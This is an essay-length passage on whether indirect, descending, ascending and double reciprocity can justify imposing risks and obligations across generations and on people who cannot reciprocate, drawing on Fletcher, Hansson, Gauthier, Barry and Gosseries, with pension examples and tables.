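# Indirect and Chain Reciprocity for Risks Imposed on People Who Cannot Reciprocate

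## How reciprocity is used to justify risk, and whom it leaves out

Reciprocity means returning a favour for a favour or a burden for a burden. Lawyers and philosophers have used it to explain why people may fairly expose one another to certain dangers without asking permission each time. Driving is the usual example. Drivers endanger one another, but they all gain from being free to drive, and few people think a careful motorist wrongs the others merely by driving. An aeroplane flying over houses is different because it might fall on the people below, who do not endanger it in return by anything they do at home.

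People who are not yet born cannot reciprocate the risks that the living impose on them, just as the householders cannot reciprocate the pilot's, and the same is true of many people in distant countries. Radioactive waste that leaks in the year 2500 could harm whoever lives above it, and those people will never have been able to harm or help the ones who buried it. Theories of indirect reciprocity, in which someone repays a benefit by helping a third person, are attempts to extend reciprocity to such people. These attempts matter in practice because reciprocity, as Gentile and Sacconi (2026) observe in *Justice Across Generations*, plays a central role in current policy debates about sharing burdens and benefits, including policies meant for the future. Whether a chain of giving can extend that far depends partly on what reciprocity is for, and writers on risk have used it for quite different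 purposes than writers on justice have.

### Fletcher: who must pay when a risk runs one way

Tort law governs when an injured person can claim compensation from whoever injured her. George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) proposes that she has a right to compensation when the risk that injured her was greater in degree than, and different in order from, the risks she was imposing on the other party. Fletcher calls such risks nonreciprocal. When two parties expose each other to roughly the same danger, the risk is reciprocal, and neither can claim compensation just because an accident happened. Two planes flying in the same area impose reciprocal risks, so after a mid-air collision a pilot or owner is liable only for negligence. If a plane crashes into a house, the risk is nonreciprocal, and the plane's owner must pay even if everyone was careful.

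His leading example is *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case in which water from a new reservoir broke through an abandoned shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The courts found for Fletcher, the mine operator, even though building the reservoir was lawful. Fletcher the scholar thinks the judges never quite explained why. One of them said that the water would do mischief if it escaped, but so would water in a pipe or oil in a furnace tank. On his reading, the mine operator won because the mine posed no comparable danger to the reservoir. He would expect the opposite result if the reservoir were in textile country, among mills and dams, because everyone there exposes everyone else to the risk of flooding.

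A defendant can be liable without having behaved badly. In a Minnesota case of 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to another man's dock through a two-day storm because putting to sea would have been foolhardy. The dock suffered $500 in damage, and the court still awarded the dock owner that sum. Fletcher opposes what he calls the paradigm of reasonableness, under which a victim bears her own loss whenever the risky activity does more good than harm overall. He thinks fairness between two people should not depend on the welfare of everyone else. He proposes instead that people have an equal right to security, each to as much as is compatible with the same amount for all.

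His test determines who gets compensation but leaves open whether anyone may impose the risk. He accepts that society will often need to distribute risk unequally, and he denies that a victim can have an activity stopped just because its risk is nonreciprocal. Compensation substitutes for the security she has lost. He also excuses a defendant who could not have known of the danger, though in his view the victim keeps her right and only loses the ability to collect from that defendant.

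The arrangement fails for someone who will live five centuries from now, because she will have a clear nonreciprocal injury but nobody left to sue. A fund could pay her if somebody sets one up and it lasts.

Some philosophers doubt that nonreciprocity matters in itself. In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Adam Slavny considers whether fairness, standing or causation could explain why it matters, and finds none of these rationales compelling. Working through cases, he argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. The first does not help to justify imposing risks on the unborn, who cannot avoid anything that happens before they exist. Who benefits is also central to the other main account of fair risk.

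### Hansson: when one person may expose another to risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, takes up the question that Fletcher leaves open. He starts from the premise that each person has a prima facie right not to have her health or property put at risk by other people's actions. A prima facie right holds unless something overrides it. Enforced without exception, this right would make social life impossible, since nobody could drive through a town where anyone else lived. Hansson calls the task of determining when the right is overridden the exemption problem.

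Hansson rejects several familiar answers. One is to ignore risks below some probability. He follows Robert Nozick, who pointed out that a tradition that treats stealing a pin as a violation of rights has no natural place to set a minimum harm. Hansson sees no principled way for it to set a minimum probability either. He also rejects requiring actual consent, because that would give each resident a veto over her neighbours' cars and coal fires.

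Professional risk analysts usually add up the benefits and the probability-weighted harms and approve whatever comes out ahead. Hansson objects that they ignore who receives the benefits and who bears the harms. He describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will then have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or vent the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so an analyst using this method would send the repairman in. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman.

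His own criterion comes from mending one rule after another:

1. A risk is acceptable if a greater benefit outweighs it. This fails because the benefit may go to someone other than the person at risk.
2. The benefit must go to the person at risk. This is too strict: a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from a stranger's driving, and could therefore forbid it.
3. People may also share in a practice that exposes all of them to the same risk, if each gains from it overall. This brings back driving, since the resident may drive too.
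4. The risks need not be the same, so long as the whole social system of risk-taking works to the person's advantage.
5. The system must also be equitable, so that she gets a fair share of the advantages.

The fourth step matters most for people far away. Suppose Anna lives beside a factory whose product she never buys, and uses things made in a distant town. Bo lives beside the factory in that town and buys only what Anna's local factory makes. They have never met and are exposed to different chemicals, but each bears a small risk that benefits the other. Hansson treats this as an exchange, and notes that real exchanges run through much longer chains. The fifth step answers a worry about class. The fourth rule could be satisfied even if one class led a protected life while another did all the dangerous work and was only marginally better off than it would be outside society. The final version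 therefore makes a person's exposure acceptable only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Hansson had published this criterion in 2003 and returned to it in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), in a chapter on fair exchanges of risk that also discusses justice and equal influence. He is more cautious in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, where he offers reciprocal exchange as part of a solution and suggests that an equitable system might have to remove or compensate for inequalities that disease and disability cause.

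Hansson and Fletcher differ on how to treat a person who can give nothing back. By Fletcher's measure, a woman born in 2300 imposes no risk on people alive today, so every danger they leave her is nonreciprocal. Hansson's final rule, read literally, requires that the system benefit her, and fairly, but not that she endanger or benefit anyone. She might inherit medicines, power stations and a great deal of knowledge from the same society that left her its waste, so she could conceivably fall within the exemption.

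The rule's appeal is less clear in the case of the woman born in 2300. The rule is attractive for Anna and Bo because each carries a risk for the other, and her case lacks that exchange. Her position also partly resembles that of the workers in the two-class society, since other people choose the risks and she carries them. Another difficulty is what to compare her life with when judging whether she has gained an "advantage". Large policies change who meets whom, and so who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that more than a million babies may owe their existence to the Erasmus student exchange programme. Someone who would never have existed without a policy cannot easily complain that she would have been better off without it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it arises for most accounts of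 harm to future people, including those that don't rely on reciprocity.

### Justice as reciprocity

An older line of thought bases justice itself on reciprocity. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that rules of justice have a point only under certain conditions, which later writers call the circumstances of justice. Goods must be scarce, but not desperately so. People must be generous only up to a point, and near enough to equal in strength that each has reason to come to terms with the rest. Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among human beings but were too weak ever to make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought people should treat these creatures gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice.

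John Rawls adopted these circumstances in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he described society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) gives a starker version, centered on the cooperative surplus. If two people working alone would each produce 10 units, and together they produce 30, the surplus is 10, and both have reason to agree on a division that makes cooperation worthwhile for each. For Gauthier, principles of justice are the terms of such an agreement, so a person who adds nothing to the surplus has nothing to bargain with.

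This leads to the non-reciprocity problem. If justice holds only between people who can benefit or harm one another, the living seem to owe nothing as a matter of justice to people in the remote future, who can do neither to them. The living can use up resources or leave dangers behind, and future people cannot punish them for it. Joseph Addison joked about this three centuries ago, describing an old college Fellow who was pressed to do something for the good of his successors and replied that he "would fain see Posterity do something for us".

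Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher best known for his work on climate change, describes the difficulty as a collective action problem in which each generation can take a benefit now that harms its successors. Every generation except the earliest would do better if all of them held back. But when its turn comes, each does better by taking the benefit, and later generations can do nothing to change that.

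Most philosophers who accept that future people fall outside justice still accept limits on how we may treat them, which can come from benevolence or from Hume's requirement of gentle treatment. But on this view, what future people receive is a gift rather than the repayment of a debt, so they have no complaint if it turns out to be small. Rawls provided for later generations through a separate principle of just savings.

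### Why the same fact leads to opposite conclusions

If a town stands over buried waste in the year 2500, its inhabitants cannot endanger or help the people who buried it. For Fletcher, this makes the risk entirely nonreciprocal, and anyone it injures has a right to compensation. On Hansson's account, burying the waste requires more justification than driving does, because there is no ordinary exchange to override the townspeople's right to safety. A strict follower of Gauthier would conclude from the same fact that the townspeople have no claim of justice, which makes the burial easier to defend.

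Fletcher and Hansson reach different conclusions from Gauthier because they start by giving everyone a right, and use reciprocity to explain when that right gives way. Without reciprocity, the right stays intact. Gauthier supposes that claims of justice arise only where there are gains from cooperation to divide, so he holds that nothing is owed to someone outside such cooperation.

Someone could accept both Gauthier's view and Fletcher's, so citing Fletcher is not enough to answer Gauthier. The right to equal security might belong only to members of a cooperating society. Fletcher's wording allows this reading, since he ascribes the right to all individuals "in society", and tort law deals with people who can appear before the same court. But Fletcher (1986), looking back on the article in *This Week's Citation Classic*, traced the reciprocity test to Kantian principles, which suggests that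 he would ground the right in people's equal standing rather than in a bargain. Hansson defends his prima facie right by arguing that assuming it accounts for important moral intuitions, which will not satisfy a reader who thinks that moral claims need a basis in mutual advantage.

Two questions need separate answers: what gives people who cannot reciprocate a claim on anybody, and, if they have a claim, what could justify exposing them to risk.

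Brian Barry, among others, held that a person can have a valid claim of justice whether or not she can harm or benefit anyone. On that view, the inhabitants of the town in 2500 have claims like everybody else's. This leaves most questions about risk open, because people with full claims face risks from others every day, and an absolute ban on leaving any danger to posterity would be about as unworkable as an absolute ban on cars. A philosopher who accepts Barry's view still has to explain which risks are permissible. The usual justification is that people expose one another to risk for mutual gain, but the town's inhabitants cannot take part in that exchange.

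Reciprocity might also justify a duty that gives little guidance about risk. Suppose that each generation must hand on at least as much as it received. The living could use this rule to judge roughly how large the inheritance should be, but not whether a richer inheritance makes up for a one per cent chance of losing all of it.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity, and what counts as a generation

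In direct reciprocity, which Gauthier's two producers practise, A benefits B and B returns the benefit to A. In indirect reciprocity, A benefits B and B repays the debt by benefiting C. A man whose neighbour taught him to read for free might repay her by teaching someone else's child. Evolutionary biologists also use "indirect reciprocity" for a different pattern, in which A helps B and a third party who knows A's reputation later helps A. Philosophers of intergenerational justice usually use the term in the first sense. They have proposed three main ways that giving can link generations: descending and ascending reciprocity, which are indirect, and double reciprocity, which is a direct exchange between neighbouring generations.

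In these debates, a generation is a birth cohort, meaning everyone born in a given span of years, rather than an age group. People stay in one birth cohort for life but pass through age groups, so a tax on the young to support the old might in time treat every cohort alike, even though on any given day the money goes only from young to old.

Generations overlap when their members are alive together for some time. Some people not yet born will overlap with people alive today and be able to repay them directly, but far more never will. A woman aged 30 in 2026 who lives to 85 will die in 2081. She will share 31 years with a child born in 2050, long enough for the child to grow up, pay taxes and perhaps look after her. She will never meet anyone born in 2100, but the child probably will, and theorists of chain reciprocity hope to use that link.

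### Time, power and position

The unborn and the distant poor both appear in lists of people who cannot reciprocate, but they are there for different reasons.

People in the remote future cannot reciprocate because of when they live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they and the living share no cooperation or exchanges in kind, and the asymmetry of power between them is permanent. The living can shape later people's circumstances and even their desires. By depleting a natural resource, they can impose a risk that later people will have too few decent options. Nobody in 2500 can affect how well life goes for a person in 2026, and no treaty or transfer of wealth would change that. Some philosophers qualify this claim on the ground that people have interests in what happens after their deaths.

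People in other countries are alive now, so timing does not stop them from returning a benefit or a harm, but a lack of power or a position outside the relevant exchanges can. A worker in a poor country who makes goods for a foreign company under dangerous conditions takes part in an exchange, but with few other jobs on offer she cannot insist on safer conditions. A farmer whose harvests suffer from another continent's pollution may have no dealings with the polluters, and so nothing to withhold from them. Barry stressed that power among contemporaries is fluid, and both people's situations could change within their lifetimes. Their countries might grow rich, join an alliance, or gain access to a court that the polluters respect.

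An uncomfortable consequence for a follower of Gauthier is that the farmer's claims of justice would change with her country's bargaining power, and a strong state could keep its obligations small by keeping its neighbours weak. For someone who begins from Hansson's right against risk, the farmer differs from a person who will be born in 2500 because those who impose the risk could ask her, pay her, or give her a say in the decision. They can be criticised for failing to do so, but not for failing to do the same for the future person, since that is impossible.

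## Descending reciprocity: owing the next generation because of the last

The woman who is 30 in 2026 has inherited drained farmland, vaccines, courts and a written language from people who died before she was born. Under descending reciprocity, this inheritance gives her a duty to those who come later. She and her contemporaries cannot repay the dead, so they owe a return to the child born in 2050, who will in turn owe something to people born in 2100. People born in 2100 therefore have a claim on that child, but not directly on the woman.

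### What each generation has to hand on

The usual statement of the model comes from the philosopher Axel Gosseries's *Theories of intergenerational justice* (2008), which splits it into two maxims. The justificatory maxim, which gives the reason for the duty, is that each generation "owes something to the next generation because it received something from the previous one". The substantive maxim sets the amount, requiring a generation to hand its successor "a capital at least equivalent to the one it inherited from the previous one".

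Capital here means generational capital, everything of value that one generation hands to the next, from roads and forests to laws and technical knowledge. Write K(t) for the capital that generation t inherits and K(t+1) for the capital it leaves to generation t+1. The substantive maxim is then a one-line rule:

K(t+1) ≥ K(t)

Gosseries calls any excess of K(t+1) over K(t) generational savings, and any shortfall dissavings. A generation that inherits 1,000 units and leaves 900 has dissaved 100 and broken the rule. If it leaves 1,000, it has complied. It may leave 1,100, but nobody can demand the extra 100.

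Stopping at 1,000 follows from the ordinary idea of a fair return. In *Do Countries Have Moral Obligations?*, the political philosopher Brian Barry describes justice as reciprocity as requiring people to return the benefits they receive, equal value for equal value. A generation that leaves as much as it inherited has made an equal return, and anything more is a gift. If it leaves less, it has kept something without making a return for it.

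Only the size of the inheritance matters under this rule. Gosseries deliberately sets aside what it should consist of, so a generation could fell a forest and leave a railway, provided that the railway is worth as much. How to compare their value is a separate question. People may also live off what they inherit. For example, farmers can eat the harvest as long as they leave the soil as fertile as they found it.

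Gosseries distinguishes descending reciprocity from the theory behind the popular saying that we do not inherit the Earth from our ancestors but borrow it from our children. Borrowers have to return a thing because it already belongs to someone else. In descending reciprocity, the children own nothing in advance, and the living owe them something only because the living received something from an earlier generation.

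### The case for the chain

The model appeals to anyone who thinks that justice is a matter of reciprocity, because it gives us duties to people who have never done anything for us and who may never give us as much as we give them. Unlike in Gauthier's theory, their contribution doesn't matter, because somebody else has already supplied the benefit that calls for a return.

The model also handles the non-identity problem fairly well. A generation that inherited 1,000 units and left 600 has failed to make its return, whoever its successors turn out to be. The shortfall can be calculated by comparing the two inheritances, without comparing anyone's actual life with a life she might have had.

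Descending reciprocity is also modest in what it demands. A utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of welfare, will usually require early generations to save, because a bag of seed sown now feeds more people later than it would feed today. Gosseries points out that if generations continue indefinitely, this sacrifice might ultimately benefit nobody, since every generation would have to save for the next. In *What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, a later summary of his views, Gosseries (2024) remarks that activists tend to fear doing too little for the future, while theorists struggle to produce an account that doesn't sacrifice too much for it. A rule that each generation should leave as much as it found avoids both plundering the future and endless saving, at least when everyone follows it.

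Lawrence Becker gave the fullest moral defence of the underlying idea in *Reciprocity* (1986). He argues that reciprocity is a basic virtue and that obligations to future generations rest on it, as do parental authority and the duty to obey the law. In a review of the book, A. D. M. Walker described this virtue as a disposition to make a suitable return for benefits, to resist harm rather than retaliate for it, and to make restitution for harm one has caused.

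Becker first argues that the disposition to reciprocate is worth having because a productive social life depends on exchanges, which people will not keep up unless they can generally count on a return. Among contemporaries, the obligations this disposition produces come from people's dealings with one another. Obligations to future generations, with whom people have no dealings, come from the good things people have received from their predecessors.

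A creditor's claim is against a particular debtor for a particular sum and ends when the debtor pays, whereas a person with Becker's virtue wants to respond fittingly to having been helped. If her benefactors are out of reach, helping their successors may be the most fitting response left to her, and it continues the sort of exchange that benefited her. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* offers a related argument that draws on the ethics of care. Each generation depends on earlier ones and is therefore indebted to them, and the paper traces responsibility for later generations to this dependence.

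Becker did not think his principle would be easy to apply. It can be hard to say what counts as a fitting return even between two people face to face. It is harder across generations, because the return has to be good for its recipients, and people with no clear idea of what their successors will value will not know what to pass on. Becker also held that reciprocity generally favours those who are socially closest when interests conflict, so a grandchild would come before a stranger in the year 2500.

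The stranger in 2500 has another reason to rely on the chain. In *A Justiça Intergeracional e A Metáfora do Refúgio de Montanha*, which compares the planet to a mountain hut, Gosseries (2011) observes that a generation can hardly ever transfer anything directly to people beyond the next generation, except for what he calls time bombs. If the living want their great-grandchildren to inherit something, they depend almost entirely on the two generations in between.

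### The toffee apple

Barry asked how accepting and enjoying a toffee apple from one stranger could possibly oblige a man to buy one for a different stranger. David Cormack (2019) reports in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice* that other writers frequently cite this example as the canonical refutation of indirect reciprocity.

Barry's example is persuasive because it fits a widely shared view about when people incur debts. In his encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity*, Becker (1998) notes that philosophers disagree about whether people must make a return for every good they receive or only for those they invite. Most think reciprocity is unproblematic only where the transactions are fully voluntary. Becker must side with the minority for his argument about future generations to work, because people don't choose the benefits they are born into, such as sewers.

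Gosseries grants that a simple donation may not be enough to create a debt. But he argues that a generation that keeps everything for itself is a free-rider, because it takes advantage of the sacrifices that all the earlier generations made.

Whether this answers Barry depends on how closely an inheritance resembles a toffee apple. The story would be different if the stranger was following a custom of the pier, by which everyone who gets a toffee apple buys the next one, and went without his tea to pay for it. A man who knows this and walks off eating looks worse than the man in Barry's version. But he could still have refused the apple, which a newborn baby cannot do with an inheritance. One could say that the duty falls only on adults who keep drawing on what they inherited, but adults cannot reasonably refuse some of it either, such as the germ theory of disease.

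It may be better to stop looking for consent and consider how little the rule can require. A generation never has to pass on more than it received, and it has had the use of the inheritance in the meantime. That makes the duty easier to accept than a debt created by an unrequested favour, as when a man washes a car's windscreen at the traffic lights and then asks for money. The man in Barry's example has to buy a second toffee apple to pass on because he has eaten the first. But using a language or a theorem doesn't use it up, so the duty to pass it on is mostly a duty not to destroy it. For oil, which does get used up, and bridges, which fall down unless somebody pays to repair them, the duty is more demanding, and Barry's question still has some force.

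The free-rider reply also covers less than the substantive maxim does, because it applies only to taking advantage of other people's sacrifices. Nobody sacrificed anything to put uranium in the ground, and earlier generations left it there mainly because they had no use for it. The living still inherited it as part of their capital, so the maxim requires them to leave either the uranium or something equally valuable, and that duty needs some other support.

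Cormack, who defends an account based on indirect reciprocity, tries to supply a reason that would cover natural resources. He thinks it would be wrong for a generation to use up vast amounts of a resource even if this did not affect the material prospects of later generations, because it would be taking more than its fair share and depriving later people of chances to use the resource in their own projects. Many readers will agree, but the reason would be just as good if no earlier generation had passed the resource down, so it is hard to see what reciprocity contributes to it.

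### Debts to the dead

A man who owes his neighbour £50 does not normally clear the debt by giving £50 to someone else's child. Someone who accepts that she owes a return for what she received from the last generation can still ask why it should go to the next one. Gosseries (2009), in *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity*, treats this as a separate objection from the question of why a gift should create an obligation at all.

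People owe the next generation for what they received from the last partly because the givers have died and cannot be repaid. This explanation works better for distant predecessors than for parents, who usually live for decades after their children grow up and can be repaid directly, for instance by their children paying for their pensions. If a generation had repaid its parents in full that way, a debt to its own children would need some further explanation.

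Gosseries argues that if a duty to the third party cannot exist without a duty to the original giver, the justificatory maxim presupposes duties to the dead. In his view, such duties make sense only if the dead still exist in some morally relevant way, which many people deny. Individuals are free to take either view, but a liberal state is supposed to stay neutral between its citizens' metaphysical beliefs and their ideas of a good life. It would therefore struggle to justify telling a taxpayer who believes death is the end of a person that she must pay for soil conservation because of what she owes to dead farmers.

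His own railway comparison suggests one solution. A passenger without a ticket acts unfairly even if the people who built the line are all dead, and perhaps that unfairness is enough to create an obligation even if there is no creditor. Yet somebody ought to be able to complain of it. If the dead cannot, the obvious complainants are the people who inherit a ruined line, and since their complaint is good whoever built the line, the past gift explains very little of the obligation.

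A second possibility is to think of the inheritance as a trust, an idea Gosseries notes in the Japanese constitution. When someone leaves property in trust for a child, the trustee owes duties to the child, and a court can enforce them without asking whether the person who set up the trust survives in any sense. A neutral state could therefore accept the arrangement. But the child has a claim on the property from the beginning, which brings the theory back to the saying about borrowing the Earth from our children. The living would still have a duty, but it would no longer be a duty to make a return for a benefit. Another problem is that most of what the living inherited came with no instructions.

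Others accept the debt to past people and try to explain it through membership of a community that outlives its members. *Inherited Obligations and Generational Continuity* (1999) examines this belief and quotes David Miller's defence of nationality, which holds that because our forebears toiled and shed blood to build and defend the nation, those born into it "inherit an obligation to continue their work". A nation still exists after the people who built it have died, which eases the worry that the debt is owed to nobody. But citizens disagree about nations as deeply as they do about the afterlife, so a neutral state can rely on this explanation little more than on one that assumes an afterlife. A duty to continue a nation's work would also mainly benefit that nation's later members and give little to foreigners who live downwind of it.

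### First generations and new inventions

The justificatory maxim imposes a duty only on those who received something. Gosseries asks what the maxim would imply for a first generation, if there ever was one. That generation would have received nothing, since it had no predecessors, so the maxim gives it no reason not to squander much of the capital available to it.

This isn't very worrying as a puzzle about prehistory, since every generation of humans had parents who taught them things. But Gosseries adds that every generation is the first for the goods it invents or discovers. If a generation inherits 1,000 units and develops medicines worth another 300, the rule requires it to leave only 1,000. It could use the medicines itself, burn the formulas, let the factories rot, and still comply. If every later generation did the same with its own discoveries, the inheritance would stay at 1,000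 for ever.

Most people would think burning the formulas was monstrous, particularly since passing them on takes almost no effort. But the substantive maxim doesn't forbid it, because it sets the duty by the amount a generation inherits and makes no claim on what the generation produces with it. A defender of reciprocity can point out that the chemists learned from inherited textbooks and worked in inherited laboratories, so some of the 300 units came from the 1,000. That is true, but it doesn't change what the generation owes under the maxim, just as digging up a gold coin with a borrowed spade doesn't change what the borrower owes the lender.

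The defender might revise the maxim so that each generation must match its predecessors' rate of improvement as well as their stock. If the previous generation inherited 800 units and left 1,000, it improved the inheritance by a quarter, so the next should try to leave 1,250. This fits the free-rider argument fairly well, since people would be making a sacrifice like the one others made for them. But it turns a modest rule into a demand for continual growth. How much it demands would also depend on luck, because the children of an unusually inventive generation would have to be unusually inventive themselves.

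The first generation's duties might instead come from its choice to have children. Gosseries considers the idea that people who create a new generation are causally responsible for its existence, and that their choice is morally acceptable only if they offer it decent conditions. This idea applies to the very first parents and to the inventors of medicines, and it could also explain why a generation has to repair damage it inherited. Gosseries observes that it directly explains duties only to later generations, not to earlier ones. More important here, the duty would exist even if the parents had received nothing, so it isn't a duty of reciprocity.

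### When the next generation is larger or smaller

The argument so far does not depend on population size. Suppose a generation of 100 people inherits 1,000 units, or 10 each, and the next generation has either 150 people or 50. The first generation could pass on the same total or the same amount per person, which would be 1,500 units for 150 people and 500 for 50.

| Size of the next generation | Passing on the same total | Passing on the same amount a head |
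|---|---|---|
| 150 people | 1,000 units, or 6.7 a head | 1,500 units, or 10 a head |
| 50 people | 1,000 units, or 20 a head | 500 units, or 10 a head |

The 100 people received 1,000 units between them, or 10 each, so reciprocity supports passing on 1,000 units whether they have 150 successors or 50. Leaving 10 units to each of 150 successors looks fairer to those successors, but each of the 100 would have to contribute 15 units after receiving 10. With 50 successors, leaving 10 units each would take only 5 units from each of the 100. They would keep the other 5 and, by the standard of the free-rider argument, be free riding on half of what they received.

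Gosseries reaches the same result in general terms. He calls a theory demo-sensitive if it adjusts what a generation owes to the relative sizes of the generations, and he classes indirect reciprocity as not demo-sensitive. Utilitarian theories, egalitarian theories and theories based on giving everyone enough are demo-sensitive. In his example, 10 people precede 100. If nobody had to produce the inheritance, an egalitarian would want the 100 to have ten times as much as the 10. Because the 10 have to produce it, he thinks an egalitarian would probably settle for something in between. But if the 10 decided to multiply the population by ten, asking them for the whole amount might be acceptable.

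We can apply the same reasoning to the 150. If their parents chose to have large families, it seems right for the parents to provide some or all of the extra 500 units. But their choice to have more children makes it right, because they received 1,000 units regardless of how many children they later had.

The 6.7 units per person overstates the loss if people can share some of the goods without using them up. Gosseries remarks that a clean hut is just as clean for the next party of hikers if there are six of them instead of four. Similarly, a vaccine formula works as well for 150 people as for 100. If 600 of the 1,000 units are land and housing and the other 400 are knowledge, the larger generation has 4 units of land and housing per person, compared with 6 for their parents, but has all the knowledge their parents had.

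For land and housing, though, the losses accumulate. If the population keeps growing by half every generation while the total amount stays at 1,000, each person's share falls from 10 to 6.7, then 4.4, then 3.0. Every generation has followed the rule by handing on all it received, but the great-grandchildren have less than a third of what their great-grandparents had.

### What people inherited and what they need

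Gosseries returned to descending reciprocity in his book *What Is Intergenerational Justice?* (2023), where it appears as "non-decline". According to *Axel Gosseries*, Helene Weinbrenner's 2024 review of the book, he compares it with three rivals. "Better future", a utilitarian account, requires each generation to save. "Having enough" permits both saving and dissaving as long as later people end up with enough, and requires saving if they otherwise would not. The "narrow path" gives priority to the worst-off person in each generation and leaves little room for saving or dissaving. Gosseries's own view is closest to the narrow path, but less strict.

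According to Weinbrenner, his criticism of non-decline is that it does not allow net transfers. In a net transfer, one side gives more than it gets, as happens whenever a rich generation helps a poor one. The substantive maxim as he wrote it in 2008 does not prohibit this, since a generation may always leave more than it inherited. But a poor generation could not demand such a transfer as a matter of justice and could only hope for generosity.

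The book also distinguishes between duties set by what people inherited and duties set by what people need. In the 2024 summary's example, one might set the standard for what we owe the future at ten units a head, because we inherited that much on average, or at five, because people need that much for a decent or good life.

The mountain hut example shows how these standards differ when somebody breaks the rules. The hut has no warden, so its condition depends on the weather and on each party of hikers. Gosseries collected notices from real huts, including one that told hikers to leave the hut as they found it and another that told them to leave it clean and tidy. A party that finds the floor covered in rubbish can obey the first notice by leaving the rubbish there, but to obey the second they must clean it up, even though other people left it.

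Descending reciprocity requires each generation to pass on at least as much as it inherited. If one generation inherits 1,000 units and wastes a fifth of them, the next inherits 800 and owes only 800. If two later generations, however far apart, each waste a fifth of what they inherit, the inheritance falls to 640 and then 512, even if every generation in between meets its duty. Later generations may choose to rebuild, but the rule never requires them to. Gosseries calls this dependence on what earlier people left "cleronomicity" and finds something arbitrary in it. He thinks the "better future" and "narrow path" accounts can loosen this dependence by adding "from now on" to what they require. It is hard to see how non-decline could do the same, because on that account the inheritance is also the reason for the duty.

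A standard set by need does not fall when a generation leaves too little. If each generation has 100 people who need five units each, it must leave 500 to the next, whether it inherited 1,000 or 300. But a generation that inherited 1,000 could use up half of it without doing anything wrong, and one that inherited 300 would have to make up the missing 200 by itself, although it had not caused the loss. Gosseries would like a theory that is as resilient as this one but does not make a single generation do all the rebuilding.

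One could require each generation to leave either what it inherited or 500 units, whichever is higher. Those who inherit 1,000 units would then leave 1,000, and those who inherit 300 would leave 500. This would stop the decline and prevent a generation from using up a large inheritance. But reciprocity gives a reason only for the requirement to leave 1,000. People who inherited 300 units would be leaving 200 more than they received, and if they must do so, it is because their successors need it.

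## Ascending and double reciprocity: cooperation between generations that overlap

The woman who is 30 in 2026 gives to her elders as well as to her successors. Part of her monthly pay supports retirees, and she expects the child born in 2050 to do the same for her. These payments are explained by ascending and double reciprocity, which link people who are alive at the same time, rather than by descending reciprocity, which covers only what one generation leaves to the next. Someone who will depend on her juniors has a selfish reason to treat them decently. Some philosophers hope that this reason, if every generation has it, could sustain cooperation across a chain of generations even though the first and last never meet.

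### Ascending reciprocity and the pay-as-you-go pension

In ascending reciprocity, each generation supports the one before it and later receives support from the one after it. *Ageing as Equals*, Sá Valente's doctoral thesis on justice in pensions, divides the model into Gosseries's two kinds of maxim. The justificatory maxim is that we owe something to our parents because of what they did for their own parents. The substantive maxim is that we owe them at least as much as they gave. "Parents" here means the whole previous generation, including people who never had children.

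The standard case is the pay-as-you-go pension, which pays current workers' contributions directly to current retirees instead of holding the money in accounts. In return for forty years of contributions, a worker gets the expectation that younger people will one day pay for her.

This justification is odd because the child born in 2050 supposedly owes the woman something for payments she made to other people, many of whom died before the child was born. The man in Barry's example had at least eaten a toffee apple before anyone told him to buy one for a stranger. Sá Valente grants that it isn't evident how giving something to our parents obligates our children.

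Perhaps the best answer is that the child is joining a scheme from which she too will gain. Sá Valente and Gosseries (2023), in *Intergenerational Justice: Are We Measuring What Matters?*, cite a similar argument from a 1983 parliamentary statement, that workers could build up a moral claim to a future pension by paying the current elderly at least as much as they expected to receive themselves. But expecting to gain is a different reason to pay from owing a debt, and the child loses the first reason if she has good grounds to think nobody will pay her.

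Sá Valente calls a generation a first rider if it gets more out of the scheme than it puts in, and a last rider if it gets less. Because of the words "at least" in the substantive maxim, ascending reciprocity allows first riders and forbids last riders. People who were already old when the scheme began were first riders, since they drew pensions without having paid for anyone else's. In a growing economy, every generation might be a first rider, as the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1967. Ascending reciprocity therefore never requires a country to start a pension scheme, but it forbids ending or shrinking one that already exists.

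Sá Valente, an egalitarian, objects that the rule ignores how rich each generation is. He describes a "peak generation" that is better off than its parents and its children. Suppose its members each earned 100 units and gave their parents 10, while their children each earn only 60. The rule entitles them to 10 from each child, which is a tenth of what they earned but a sixth of what the child earns.

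He tries two revisions. The first excuses children who cannot pay, but it still lets the peak generation demand payments that its children can barely afford. The second applies the rule only between equally well-off generations. An egalitarian can accept this version, but it doesn't cover the unequal cases that raised the problem.

### Double reciprocity and the size of families

Double reciprocity offers a simpler reason to support the old: they raised us. Gosseries credits the concept to a 2003 work by David Cosandey. One generation pays for its children's food, schooling and care, and the children later support the people who paid. In Sá Valente's wording of the maxims, we owe our parents something because of what they have done for us, and we owe them at least as much as they transferred to us.

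The debt is now owed to people who are usually still alive when the debtor starts earning, so a state can collect it without deciding whether the dead have interests. The worry about unrequested favours remains. Parents also arguably owe their children an upbringing because they chose to have them, so a son who pays his mother back for feeding him would be repaying her for something she was obliged to give.

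How much the old can claim now depends on how many children they raised. Suppose 100 people each paid 5 units to support the previous generation, and raising a child costs 5 units.

| Children raised by 100 people | Claim under ascending reciprocity | Cost to each child | Claim under double reciprocity | Cost to each child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 500 units | 3.3 units | 750 units | 5 units |
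| 50 | 500 units | 10 units | 250 units | 5 units |

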